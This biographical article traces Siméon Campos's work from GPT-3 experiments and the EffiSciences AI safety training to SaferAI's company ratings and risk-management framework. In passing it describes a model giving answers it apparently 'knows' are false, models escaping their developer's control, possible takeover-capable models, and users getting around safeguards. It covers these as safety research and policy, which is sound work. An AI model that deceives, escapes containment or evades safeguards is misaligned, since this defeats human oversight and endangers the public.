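# Siméon Campos: from AI safety training in France to SaferAI

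## Early work with language models and the founding of EffiSciences

Siméon Campos is a French specialist in the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). He is known mainly for founding SaferAI, a non-profit meant to bring to AI the kind of risk management already used in aviation and nuclear power, and for publicly criticising the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves. Before SaferAI, he co-founded EffiSciences, a French non-profit that introduced several hundred students to AI safety.

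AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether from misuse, accident or loss of human control. It includes technical research, such as studying what happens inside a neural network, and work on law and company practice. The field is young and short of people, so part of its effort goes into field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people. Much of the money and many of the recruits have come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. One place these people talk is LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI risk, where Campos writes as simeon_c.

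### Studies and a year at a startup

Little about Campos's education is public. *Simeon Campos*, a profile on the site of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that made him a fellow in 2024, covers only his working life and names no school. In an undated comment in *All of simeon_c's Comments + Replies*, he praised the École normale supérieure (ENS), a small and very selective university in Paris, and the *classes préparatoires*, the two years of intensive study before French students compete for places at such schools. He wrote that he knew of no institution with a denser concentration of scientific talent than the ENS. He was comparing the elites of different countries, and did not say that he had attended the ENS or a *classe préparatoire*.

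*New GPT3 Impressive Capabilities*, a blog post Campos wrote in the spring of 2022, gives slightly better evidence. He compared a language model's summary of a field with "one of my courses", which suggests that he was still a student or had recently been one. He also asked the model for researchers in growth theory and natural resource economics, so economics may have been part of what he studied. He mentioned that he was following AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory curriculum on the risks of very capable AI.

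According to Foresight Institute, he had by then already spent a year, in 2021, on a startup that built products with large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The profile doesn't give the company's name, its product or his role. The same text appears in Foresight Institute's *2024 Fellow Simeon Campos*, and Campos or SaferAI probably supplied it, so the two pages count as one source.

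### Testing GPT-3 from the outside

The spring post was the first of two about InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions. Campos had already used the original GPT-3, and after about twelve hours with InstructGPT he was clearly impressed. He no longer had to search for the right wording, and he usually got a good answer within one or two attempts. He used the model to brainstorm, to check for major arguments he had missed on a topic, and to find analogies for teaching.

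He also found that GPT-3 made up references, a problem chatbot users would soon know well. *New GPT3 Impressive Capabilities* reports that when he asked for references, the researchers were real and relevant but the titles of their papers were fake. Two of the four books on one reading list did not exist. Campos explained that the model is optimised for plausible text rather than true text. He could not explain some of its other behaviour, such as why an extra line break in the prompt could change the answer even with the randomness setting at zero.

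The follow-up, *Is GPT3 a Good Rationalist?*, dated 7 April 2022 on simeon_c's LessWrong profile, examined that gap between the plausible and the true. Campos asked the model to make the best case against nuclear power, then asked a factual question about nuclear plants and carbon dioxide. The model wrongly replied that scientists had reached no consensus on whether the plants emit significant amounts. When he had it argue for nuclear power first, it answered correctly. He called this motivated reasoning, comparing the model to people who bend facts to defend a position they already hold. In another exchange, he countered a false claim about climate by citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the model switched to a different argument.

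Campos also tested the model on forecasting. He thought its probabilities were "pretty good" on the narrow range of questions it would answer, but when he asked it to judge whether other people's forecasts were overconfident, it failed badly about half the time. He proposed giving a model questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and comparing its record with the site's, because he thought the plausible answer and the true answer were closest in forecasting.

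The post has wider interest because Campos linked its examples to "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned when its training rewards something else. The Alignment Research Center was then studying this problem in theory. In the nuclear example, the correct answer was available to the model, but the context led it to give a different one. Campos suggested that researchers with access to a model's internals could use such cases to test whether it processes true statements differently from merely plausible ones. He did not run this test himself. His evidence was a handful of hand-picked exchanges, without error rates, and some of his prompts stopped giving the same results after OpenAI updated the model between the two posts.

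### Looking for a concept inside a model

*Extracting and Evaluating Causal Direction in LLMs' Activations*, a study of model internals, followed on 14 December 2022. It was mainly the work of Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI who signed with his first name. He credited Campos with giving feedback and prompting him "in relevant directions".

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Fabien wanted to know whether a single direction in that space could represent a single concept, such as gender. The activations $a$ can be split into a part along a direction $d$ of length one, $(a \cdot d)\,d$, and a remainder. The direction encodes gender if the part along it contains only information about gender and the remainder contains all other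 information.

To test a candidate direction, Fabien ran the model on two sentences that differ only in gender, "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". He stopped at a chosen layer and built a hybrid, with the part along $d$ from the "her" sentence and the remainder from the "his" sentence:

$$a_{\text{mix}} = (a_{\text{her}} \cdot d)\,d + \big(a_{\text{his}} - (a_{\text{his}} \cdot d)\,d\big)$$

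He then ran the remaining layers. If $d$ encodes gender, the model should continue the hybrid as it would the "her" sentence. The score is 1 if the model gives a telltale word such as "pink" the same probability after the hybrid as after the "her" sentence, and 0 if the probability is the same as after the "his" sentence.

Researchers often look for such directions with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell one kind of input from another by its activations. Fabien found that ordinary probes did badly on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They could separate sentences about women from sentences about men, but they used a different direction from the one the model used. A more elaborate technique called RLACE did much better. Fabien's method, Causal Direction Extraction, uses the test to search for a direction, adjusting $d$ step by step to bring the hybrid's output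 as close as possible to what it should be. It did slightly better than RLACE on gender, and the direction it found in English sentences also worked in French.

Among other concepts, the method did poorly on the American political left and right, and "somewhat worked" at picking out prompts full of false statements. In the comments, Fabien played down its lead over RLACE, whose results varied from run to run and might have been poor at one layer by chance. He later added a note that he was less excited about the technique. It worked much less well on ordinary web text with the names and pronouns swapped, where simpler methods still worked, and removing the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on standard tests. The finding about probes is probably the study's more useful result.

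### How EffiSciences began

Léo Dana, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Florent Berthet, who reviewed EffiSciences's first year in mid-2023, date its founding to January 2022, before any of these posts. The organisation aimed to turn scientific research toward the most pressing problems of the century, and chose to focus on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. By the time of the review it had four employees and about twenty volunteers. Campos already knew Berthet and Segerie in early 2022, since he thanked both for help with his GPT-3 posts.

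Dana and his co-authors do not list the founders, and a full list is hard to assemble from other sources. Campos's own profile and one published by CeSIA, a later French organisation, both call him a co-founder. Andréoletti, a doctoral student in computational biology at the ENS, also calls himself a co-founder and says he helped start an effective altruism group there. Tom David, a social science graduate of the ENS in Lyon, played "a pivotal role in founding" the association during his studies, according to his profile on Knowledge4Policy, a European Commission site. There may have been other founders.

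EffiSciences also worked on subjects other than AI. Andréoletti describes a report on mission-driven research, with recommendations for French research institutions, and a seminar on the same subject. The biological risks unit taught a yearly seminar at the ENS and, according to Manifund's *Biosecurity bootcamp by EffiSciences*, planned a five-day training camp under two postdoctoral researchers in virology and vaccinology. Only the AI safety unit's methods and results are public in any detail.

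### How the training worked

The unit's main product was ML4Good (Machine Learning for Good), a ten-day residential bootcamp. The organisers rented a lodge in the countryside for two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees. In the first days, the trainees programmed for about seven hours a day. They began with the basics of PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and worked up to building a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, from scratch. They then learned the basics of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. In the evenings, they attended talks and followed a condensed version of the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. Toward the end, they moved from programming to reading and small projects. The bootcamp cost about €900 per participant, far less than MLAB, the longer American-style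 course on which the organisers had modelled it.

The Turing Seminar taught similar ideas at universities as a course for credit. It had ten two-hour sessions and used about a thousand slides that Segerie had made. The course covered what current AI systems could do, then how such systems might cause serious harm, and finally interpretability. EffiSciences taught it at ENS Ulm, at ENS Paris-Saclay and in the MVA master's programme, which Dana and colleagues call the most prestigious in France for AI. EffiSciences also condensed the material into single training days, which cost about €100 in food and helped it find candidates for the bootcamp.

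Their figures for the first year are as follows.

| Activity | Attendance | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | 2 camps, 36 participants | 16 highly involved in AI safety |
| Turing Seminar | 3 courses, 40 students | 5 seeking further training, 2 due to teach the course |
| Training days | 3 days, 45 students | No count |
| EffiSciences' own hackathons | 2 events, 150 students | 3 highly involved |
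| Introductory talks | 250 students | About 10 still in contact |
| Lovelace study groups | 4 groups of 5 | Worked poorly |

The bootcamp kept far more people involved than the other activities did, with 44 percent of its participants staying closely involved, compared with 2 percent for the hackathons. Some of that difference must be selection, since people who give up ten days for an intensive course are already keen. But Dana and colleagues also had practical reasons for preferring the bootcamp. Talks gave them no quick way to see who was interested, and they concluded that students needed one-to-one contact. The hackathons, on how models perform on data unlike their training data, cost about €12,000. The organisers later thought they could have spent the money far better, and would have had students discuss the risks instead of struggling with PyTorch.

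In November 2022 EffiSciences put 20 students, most of them bootcamp graduates, into four "Lovelace groups" to work on AI safety projects largely by themselves, but the format failed. The remote groups had trouble scheduling meetings and soon stopped holding them. Some members ran out of time or motivation, and the groups did not ask for the help on offer. The organisers advised anyone trying again to set a weekly reading plan and have groups meet a mentor at least every three weeks. A regular Friday meeting at ENS Ulm, with a talk, a discussion and then shared work, succeeded and grew from a couple of people to about 15.

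Dana and colleagues estimated how much additional AI safety work people would do in the coming months because of EffiSciences. They arrived at 43 highly engaged people doing the work of 23 full-time staff, with the two bootcamps accounting for 7.4 of the 23. These estimates are rough because the organisers made them while raising funds and had no comparison group. They also counted people who were still studying or writing blog posts as "highly engaged", and included the unit's own founders and volunteers in the total.

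The review acknowledges that graduates could not find a first internship or research post, a problem that better teaching could not solve. Many of the best students in the Turing Seminar wanted internships in France, which had almost none in AI safety. The review draws two lessons from this. One was to concentrate on the very few people with enough talent and drive to get through anyway, and the other was to create openings through internships at EffiSciences and perhaps a research laboratory in Paris. These lessons are in some tension, because a field that only exceptional people can enter will stay small however many students hear about it.

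### Who did what

Foresight Institute says EffiSciences has "trained hundreds" of French students in AI safety, which is fair if "trained" is read generously. Dana and colleagues put the number of students reached at 700, but 250 of those had only heard a talk. The bootcamps, the seminar, the training days and the hackathons add up to 271 places, with more than half at hackathons and only 76 in the bootcamps or the university course. Later camps will have raised the total.

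The achievement belongs to the organisation, and other people did most of the teaching. Segerie writes in his CV that he founded ML4Good, designed its curriculum and led the first camps in France. He says he also headed the AI safety unit from 2022 to 2024 and has been head teacher of the Turing Seminar since 2022. The 2023 review, too, calls him the seminar's main teacher. Campos appears in the review once, among five people thanked for help with the text. As a co-founder, he may have done a good deal to get EffiSciences started, but none of these accounts names a camp or course that he ran.

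### What grew out of it

The bootcamp spread quickly. Alumni of the first ML4Good started a group in Lausanne, which ran its own camp in February 2023, and EffiSciences helped organisers in Germany do the same. By the end of 2024, CeSIA counted more than ten repeats, including one in Brazil. A separate organisation led by Nia Gardner was then taking over the programme and planned to run ten camps a year. Segerie now puts the number above 20 and lists former participants at the European Union's AI Office, the French AI company Mistral and LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's research organisation.

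CeSIA, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA or French Center for AI Safety, dates from March 2024. Segerie is its executive director. The people who had run the bootcamps and the ENS courses at EffiSciences brought them to CeSIA, which calls them its "historic" activities. The centre has since also built a benchmark for the safeguards that surround language models, contributed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and turned the course into a textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*.

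Two of the other founders also moved into AI policy. David is co-founder and chief executive of the GPAI Policy Lab, a French organisation that works on international cooperation over the security of general-purpose AI. He also sits on the European Union's scientific panel on AI, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Tom David*. Andréoletti is the lab's head of research. Campos had begun working on SaferAI by the end of 2022, and since then he has had a smaller role in the French training work, as an adviser to CeSIA.

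## The turn to AI governance and the case for risk management

Campos came closest to explaining why he moved from training students to AI governance (work on the laws, standards and company rules that apply to AI) in *AGI Timelines in Governance*, a long post he published as simeon_c on 19 December 2022. He argued that the best way to reduce AI risk depends on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. He divided the future into before and after 2030, partly because the date is easy to remember.

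The post is about strategy for the whole field, but one can easily apply it to his own case. An undergraduate who becomes interested in AI safety may need many years to make a real contribution. Campos thought that if AGI is more than ten years off, recruiting such students is among the most effective things anyone can do, since some of them will recruit others. If it is five to ten years off, much of that effort comes too late. He told one commenter that his own timelines were "fairly short".

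Amber Dawn Ace wrote the first draft of the post after listening to Campos explain his ideas. Campos then partly rewrote it with Nicole Nohemi and Felicity Reddel.

### Strategies for an early or a late AGI

Campos expected that if AGI came before 2030, one of fewer than 15 existing companies would build it, most likely OpenAI or DeepMind, because newcomers could not quickly match their know-how. He also thought national governments were too slow to help much in that time. So he favoured influencing the companies directly, by persuading their researchers to take the risks seriously and by improving corporate governance. He thought outreach should target senior researchers and young people motivated enough to contribute within a few years. He guessed that winning over a senior researcher would be at least ten times as valuable over the next five years as winning over a junior one, though much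 harder.

Campos also argued that short timelines called for more gambling. His example was a badly needed organisation whose would-be founders are good but not ideal. A funder with plenty of time should wait a couple of years for better founders, but if time is short it should probably fund the ones it has. He was starting an organisation himself that month.

He expected governments to have joined the race after 2030, perhaps alongside more than 50 companies. He gave China a 35 percent chance of catching up with Western companies by 2035. In that scenario, he favoured general community building, ties with Chinese researchers and work inside national governments.

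He attached a percentage to each recommendation, such as 75 percent for corporate governance. The percentages express his confidence that a strategy is more promising under one timeline than under the other, not its chance of success. Misha Yagudin commented on the post that they were confusing and that the useful number would be how much more a strategy was worth.

A commenter called alexrjl objected more fundamentally that nobody sensible has "a timeline", only a spread of probabilities over many years, and that moving the middle of that spread by two years changes the chance of AGI by any given date by only a few percentage points. High-variance bets that succeed only if AGI comes early would then appeal mainly to overconfident people. Campos agreed that large funders should hedge, and wanted them to pay for safety work in China despite his own short timelines. But he thought planning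 for every date at once would demand too much of a single person or organisation. Delaney's *What timelines to act on*, which lists Campos's post as earlier work, similarly allows for specialisation: staff at leading AI developers should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they agree on the odds.

Haydn Belfield thought Campos underrated governments. He pointed out that private firms do much of the work on cyber weapons, but states fund and direct it. He also listed what the European Union's draft AI Act would require of companies offering general-purpose AI, beginning with a risk management system. Campos replied that only strong measures would matter, such as forcing companies to keep their best models cut off from outside networks during training. He argued that once the public is watching, national governments do the least that will satisfy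 voters and the main interest groups. He conceded that the EU might be bolder, but doubted that its rules would reduce the worst risks from American and British companies.

The most heated exchange was over his advice not to publicise AGI risk to the general public. Campos feared that governments would hear only that AGI is powerful, and would join the race. Karl von Wendt, a novelist about to publish a book on the subject, answered that anyone able to build AGI was already trying, and that public worry might make reckless research less admired. Campos strongly urged him to talk to people in industry and policy before publishing, and wrote that even France could put $50 billion into AGI if it chose to.

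He had said, however, that this advice applied only while governments knew little about AGI. He posted it less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release, and within four months he was writing for policymakers himself.

### SaferAI and the debate about a pause

SaferAI's exact founding date is unclear, but it existed at least as a project by 14 December 2022, when Fabien published his study of model internals as a SaferAI researcher. In a later profile, Foresight Institute describes SaferAI's purpose as building "the infrastructure for general-purpose AI auditing and risk management". Fabien's study suggests that the group also did technical research at the start.

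Campos's work on technical standards began at about the same time. In October 2023 he said he had spent about ten months working in ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, the international and European bodies that write standards for companies and regulators. There he worked with risk specialists from fields such as medical devices and cars. He had also spent four to six months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power. His later criticism of AI companies draws heavily on the standards work and these studies.

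On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI development. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, called in *TIME* for an indefinite one. Campos and a co-author responded on 11 April with *Request to AGI organizations*, which asked OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to state their positions but did not call for a pause. They hoped one company might say under what conditions it would pause, or that it would pause if a named rival did, which would give the others something to negotiate over. If a company had good reason to keep quiet, they asked it to say so. By their count, seven DeepMind researchers and engineers had signed the open letter, but no Anthropic employees and probably no OpenAI research scientists had.

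Three days later Campos announced a newsletter, aimed mostly at policymakers, with *Navigating AI Risks (NAIR) #1*. The first issue compared a six-month pause, a complete shutdown and a slowdown that would last as long as AI systems kept failing in dangerous ways. It also covered the difficulties, including that China might benefit. Reletter's directory entry for *Navigating AI Risks* names three writers: Campos, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, and a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative listed only as Charles. The newsletter later became the SaferAI Roundup, a fortnightly set of paper summaries that a language model wrote and the staff lightly edited. They stopped it after deciding readers got little from it.

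Campos's next piece for officials, "Basic safety requirements for AI risk management", appeared on 5 July 2023 on a website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy. The summary on the OECD's page *Siméon Campos* calls for "unprecedented safety measures" in developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. According to a disclaimer there, such articles give their authors' views, not the OECD's.

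### What responsible scaling policies promise

By the autumn, supporters of a middle course had a proposal of their own, the responsible scaling policy (RSP). The idea came from ARC Evals, a model-testing team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC defines an RSP as a document in which an AI developer specifies what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to build or release more capable models without better protections. The developer tests its models as they grow, and is supposed to stop if a test shows a dangerous ability it isn't ready to handle.

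Anthropic was the first company to publish one. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own security and safety measures. ASL-3, the level at the centre of Campos's criticism, covers models that might, for instance, give real help to someone making a basic biological weapon. ASL-4 covers even more dangerous models.

### Campos's critique

Campos published "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong" on 25 October 2023, according to simeon_c's LessWrong profile. He thought that RSPs contained good ideas but that other dangerous industries already had better versions of them.

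In those industries, he argued, the developer must show that the risk is acceptably low, so not knowing the risk counts as a failure. Engineers can give a low figure for the chance of a nuclear catastrophe because they understand how reactors work and fail, but nobody understands a large language model that well. Small failures matter even if nobody is hurt, because they show that the system isn't behaving as its makers expected. Campos quoted the physicist Richard Feynman on the *Challenger* space shuttle. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights but took the safe landings as reassurance.

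Most industries follow roughly the same six steps. Campos compared RSPs with them, using the general risk standard ISO 31000 as his main reference.

| Step | What it requires | His complaint about RSPs |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits | Say how likely and how severe a harm may be | Limits refer to model abilities, with no probability of harm |
| Identify risks | Search systematically for everything that could go wrong | No such search, so combinations of abilities may go unnoticed |
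| Assess risks | Estimate the likelihood and severity of each | No estimates |
| Treat risks | Change the project until every risk is within its limit | Protections listed, but nothing to show they are enough |
| Monitor | Check during the project that the estimates still hold | Tests of models belong here, and can't replace assessment |
| Report | Tell the people exposed how much risk they bear | Anthropic would report after release, once people had borne much of the risk |

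The lack of stated limits on risk troubled Campos most. One test in ARC's proposal is whether a model could help most people with a life sciences degree develop a biological weapon as well as a specialist with a PhD could. Campos asked why the line should be "most". Without a stated limit on the risk itself, nobody can tell whether it would be acceptable for a model to help only a tenth of them this much. Anthropic's policy likewise called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own outside the company's control, which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If this then happened, outsiders could not tell whether the company had been unlucky or had managed the risk badly.

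He also attacked what he called the "white knight clause". ARC's version allowed a company to push ahead with a dangerous system if it feared that a less careful rival would otherwise build one first. The company would have to justify the decision to its board, its staff and the state. Campos thought the clause made the commitment nearly worthless, since every company believes it is one of the good ones. Anthropic had adopted a weaker version.

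### A one percent chance of catastrophe

To show what the missing numbers might be, Campos asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the yearly probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. He reported answers above 1 percent and as high as 5 percent, given how poorly developers could measure what their models could do. He wrote that if the true figure was 1 percent, the honest name for the policy would be "catastrophic scaling".

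His point of comparison was nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage, a serious accident that need not kill anyone, below 1 in 10,000 a year. The best plants in operation manage about 1 in a million. A yearly risk of 1 percent is therefore a hundred times the regulator's limit, for an incomparably worse outcome. It also builds up. Over ten years at a constant yearly probability $p$, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

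$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

which comes to about 10 percent for $p = 0.01$ and about 40 percent for $p = 0.05$.

The AI side of this comparison rests on very weak evidence. Campos did not say how many people he asked or how he chose them, and people in his circle were likely to be more worried than most. He answered the complaint that such numbers are guesswork by pointing to nuclear engineers in the 1970s, who had too few accidents to calculate a failure rate and learned to estimate risk through practice. But he never said what level of AI risk he would accept. One limit he gave as an illustration, a 1 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of people, would be extremely permissive by nuclear standards.

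### The name, and what he wanted instead

Campos objected to both words in "responsible scaling". He argued that a company that promises to scale responsibly has already decided to scale, when the right response to a bad test result might be to stop for years. Anthropic had also described its ASL-3 protections as appropriate to the danger while it was still working out how large the biological risk was. Campos believed those protections left a significant chance that Russia or China would steal a model. He feared that policymakers would overlook these problems and write this weak approach into law.

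He suggested calling the policies "voluntary safety commitments" and opening each with a notice that the company could not show its measures were sufficient and did not recommend them as public policy. He said each policy should also point to the rules that its authors thought would be sufficient. A company could promise to follow those stricter rules if all its large competitors did too, the rules were enforced, and the government allowed the companies to cooperate.

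He wanted regulation to start from existing risk management, either ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI, or a profile for general-purpose AI from the University of California, Berkeley. He admitted that the ISO standards were weak and would need a lot of work. To test Anthropic's policy directly, he proposed that an independent body choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts. They would estimate how likely particular states were to steal an ASL-3 model, what a theft might lead to, and the chances of catastrophic misuse or of an accident before the ASL-4 tests gave warning. The method would be public, though some answers might have to stay secret.

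The critique marked a change in his position. In 2022 he had preferred working with companies to working through national policy. Now, asked whether companies would adopt ambitious policies, he answered "given their track record, no", at least not without government intervention.

### The case for RSPs

The main defences of RSPs were not replies to Campos. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, had already published *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) by mid-October. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of when it should end, and that an RSP specifies that condition. In his view, companies also find it easier to give up possible future profits than present ones, so they will agree now to strict rules for models that don't exist yet. Governments could later make those rules compulsory, as they often do once most of an industry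 has voluntarily accepted a standard.

Hubinger did not think current tests were enough. He wrote that developers can test fairly reliably whether a model is able to do something dangerous, but not whether it would try. Once models might be capable of taking over, he wanted companies to stop until they understood the models' inner workings well enough to rule that out. He also expected most dangerous abilities to rise together, so measuring any of them would give warning of the rest. If so, Campos's demand for a complete list of risks is less compelling.

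Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, published *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* on 24 October, the day before Campos's post. He accepted that even very good RSPs would leave some risk, but expected them to make effective regulation more likely. In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky answered people who had asked whether he supported a pause. He had spent months helping to get RSPs adopted, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. He too thought transformative AI might come soon and that the world was not ready for it.

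The two sides largely agreed about the danger, and even about the weakness of existing policies. For that reason, a supporter of RSPs who commented under Campos's post found it "very frustrating". The commenter wrote that the important question was whether adopting RSPs now would make stronger rules easier to pass later, and that Campos had given it only a short paragraph. The commenter expected several more chances to legislate as AI grew in economic importance. Campos thought there was too little time to start with weak rules and improve them. He wrote that aviation had done this, but over decades and "crashes after crashes".

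### What happened afterwards

The British government did adopt the idea, but in a form closer to what Campos wanted than he had feared. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* keeps the word "scaling" in its term "responsible capability scaling", but also recommends thorough risk assessments, risk thresholds set in advance, and readiness to pause if the promised protections are missing. Companies are free to ignore this guidance.

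About a year after the critique, simeon_c wrote that he still agreed with much of it and was "still essentially operating on it". He recalled his opponents promising that Anthropic's policy would improve, and he found the second version "worse and less specific" than the first. His brief comment covered one revision at one company and did not go through the changes, but the argument depended on this sort of evidence. He was happier that risk management had become much more mainstream in AI, and he gave much of the credit to the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

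Hubinger's hope that other companies would follow Anthropic also partly came true. By the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Google DeepMind and Meta had published safety frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk. At the summit, experts from several AI organisations, including SaferAI, discussed those thresholds with people from the nuclear and aviation industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD's account of the discussion, notes that the different types of threshold still had no universally accepted definitions.

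## SaferAI's people and work, and Campos's change of role

SaferAI is a French non-profit that scores AI companies on how they manage risk, studies how to quantify the harm their models could do, and tries to get risk management into technical standards and law. Much of this work follows from Campos's 2023 complaint about RSPs. If no company has set a limit on risk or shown that it stays within one, someone has to work out how such a limit would function and check how close companies come to meeting it.

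### Money and staff

In *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, Chow (2024) named Founders Pledge, a non-profit, and the investor Jaan Tallinn as SaferAI's main funders. SaferAI has other institutional and private donors, but it told Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, that it could not name them all in public. Its leaders thought they could use another €2 million or more. They planned to spend part of the next $300,000 on a salary for Campos, who was running the organisation unpaid and living on other grants.

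One donor on the site, Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research group FAR.AI, gave SaferAI most of the $125,000 he had left to donate. He thought it had quickly become a reputable source on AI risk management and standards. But he thought fast growth under inexperienced leaders would strain its management, and that working on ratings, standards and policy advice at once would make this worse. The project description includes Campos among the junior staff.

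The more experienced people came from other fields. Malcolm Murray, the head of research, had been chief of research for risk and audit at Gartner, a research and advisory company. According to GovAI's *Malcolm Murray*, he is a "superforecaster", a title the Good Judgment Project gave to the best performers in its forecasting tournaments. The Org's *Malcolm Murray* lists him as joining SaferAI in September 2024. He leads the work on quantifying AI risk, which began with cyberattacks. James Gealy, the head of standards, had been an engineer in aviation. Gábor Szórád, the head of product, had managed teams of more than 8,000 people. Cornelia Kutterer, once Microsoft's senior director of EU government affairs, advises the organisation.

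Chloé Touzet, the head of policy, spent five years as a researcher at the OECD and wrote her doctorate at Oxford on taxes that benefit low-income groups. The OECD's page *Chloé Touzet* describes her job as getting policymakers in France, Europe and elsewhere to promote good risk management for general-purpose AI. By 2026 her title was policy lead, according to European Forum Alpbach's page *Chloé Touzet*.

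Campos's work is hardest to separate from that of Henry Papadatos, the managing director, who did technical research on language models at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley before joining SaferAI. According to OECD's *Henry Papadatos*, he "spearheaded" SaferAI's ratings of AI companies, while according to Campos's profile, SaferAI developed them "under his direction". Both accounts can be true, since Campos ran the organisation and presented the ratings to the press, while Papadatos led the project and Szórád worked on the product side.

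### The first ratings

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024, scoring six companies on a scale from 0 (no risk management) to 5 (strong risk management). Its researchers read what each company had published and judged how well it identified risks, whether it had set a limit on them, and what it did to reduce them. They did not test any models. *TIME* corrected its article on this point, because SaferAI had assessed the companies' own red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws).

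Anthropic came first with 2.2, which counted as "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", Meta and the French company Mistral "very weak", and xAI, Elon Musk's company, got zero. Campos told Chow that xAI had published almost nothing about risk management, and that he hoped this would change within six months. Yoshua Bengio endorsed the ratings, saying "We can't let them grade their own homework". Campos saw the ratings as a stopgap until governments made such assessments themselves.

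All six companies did worst on setting a limit. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's own account of the ratings on LessWrong, explains why this mattered to it. It describes a conversation the staff had often encountered about whether Anthropic's ASL-3 protections were good enough. One person objects that some scenario could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance at about 5 percent and finds that acceptable, since holding back has dangers too. They are then arguing about how much risk the world should bear, which no test of the model can settle. A company that picks a capability threshold has already taken a position on that question, knowingly or not. SaferAI wanted companies to put their position in writing so that outsiders could challenge it.

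A commenter on the post questioned the focus on leading companies, arguing that if open-source developers reach the same capabilities a few years later, the harms will occur however responsibly the big companies behave. The ratings don't address this problem, because they could at best improve the behaviour of the companies they cover.

### From a tolerable risk to a required safeguard

The ratings relied on a scheme for how a developer should manage risk, which SaferAI published in full in February 2025. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) lists Campos and Papadatos as equal lead authors. The other authors were Touzet, Murray, Otter Quarks and Fabien Roger, presumably the Fabien of the 2022 study of model internals, who had by then moved to Redwood Research.

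In their scheme, a developer starts with the risks that researchers have already described, and may leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. The developer then searches for risks nobody has listed by letting testers explore the model without a fixed set of dangers in mind. In the paper's example, a developer who worries only about what a model learned about biology in training might miss that a model able to read very long documents can pick up dangerous knowledge while someone is using it. For each serious risk, the developer writes out the steps that would lead to harm, as nuclear engineers do for reactor accidents, so that experts can estimate how likely each step is.

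The developer also needs a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. Ideally this combines a probability, a severity and a period of time. If severity is hard to measure, the developer can instead set a maximum probability for a scenario, such as a 10 percent chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and his co-authors think regulators should set the tolerance, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Until regulators do the same for AI, Campos and his co-authors think companies should set their own tolerance, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

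A developer can't directly measure a model's yearly probability of disaster, so it translates its risk tolerance into thresholds for two things it can measure. A key risk indicator tracks how dangerous the model is, for example by its score on a test of some skill. A key control indicator tracks how well the protections work, for example by how often users get around them. Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold that the protections must meet once the model crosses the risk threshold.

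The paper illustrates this with a fictional rule about hacking:

- **Tolerance:** less than a 1 percent chance a year of economic damage above $500 million.
- **Trigger:** the model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.
- **Safeguard:** the developer must maintain security level 3, on a published scale of protection against theft of a model.

The paper doesn't give a calculation behind the rule, but a much simplified one with invented probabilities shows how the parts connect. Suppose that the damage can happen only if criminals steal the model and then use it. The tolerance requires that

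$$p_{\text{theft}} \times p_{\text{damage}} < 0.01$$

where $p_{\text{theft}}$ is the chance of theft in a year and $p_{\text{damage}}$ is the chance that the thieves then cause that much damage. If a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench would give them a 20 percent chance, the yearly risk of theft must be below 5 percent. Security level 3 is enough if it achieves that. If a better model would give them a 50 percent chance, the risk of theft must be below 2 percent, and the old level of security may no longer do. Once the developer has fixed the tolerance and the capability, the necessary protection follows. If it can't provide that protection, it has to stop development until it can.

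Protections come in three kinds. Containment keeps people from stealing the model, or the model from escaping. Deployment measures, such as filters on inputs and outputs, limit what users can do with it. For models capable of serious harm, the developer also needs what Campos and colleagues call assurance processes, which provide positive evidence that the model won't cause it. They acknowledged in the paper that, as of early 2025, nobody had shown such a process giving high assurance for a large language model, so they asked companies for a credible plan to develop one.

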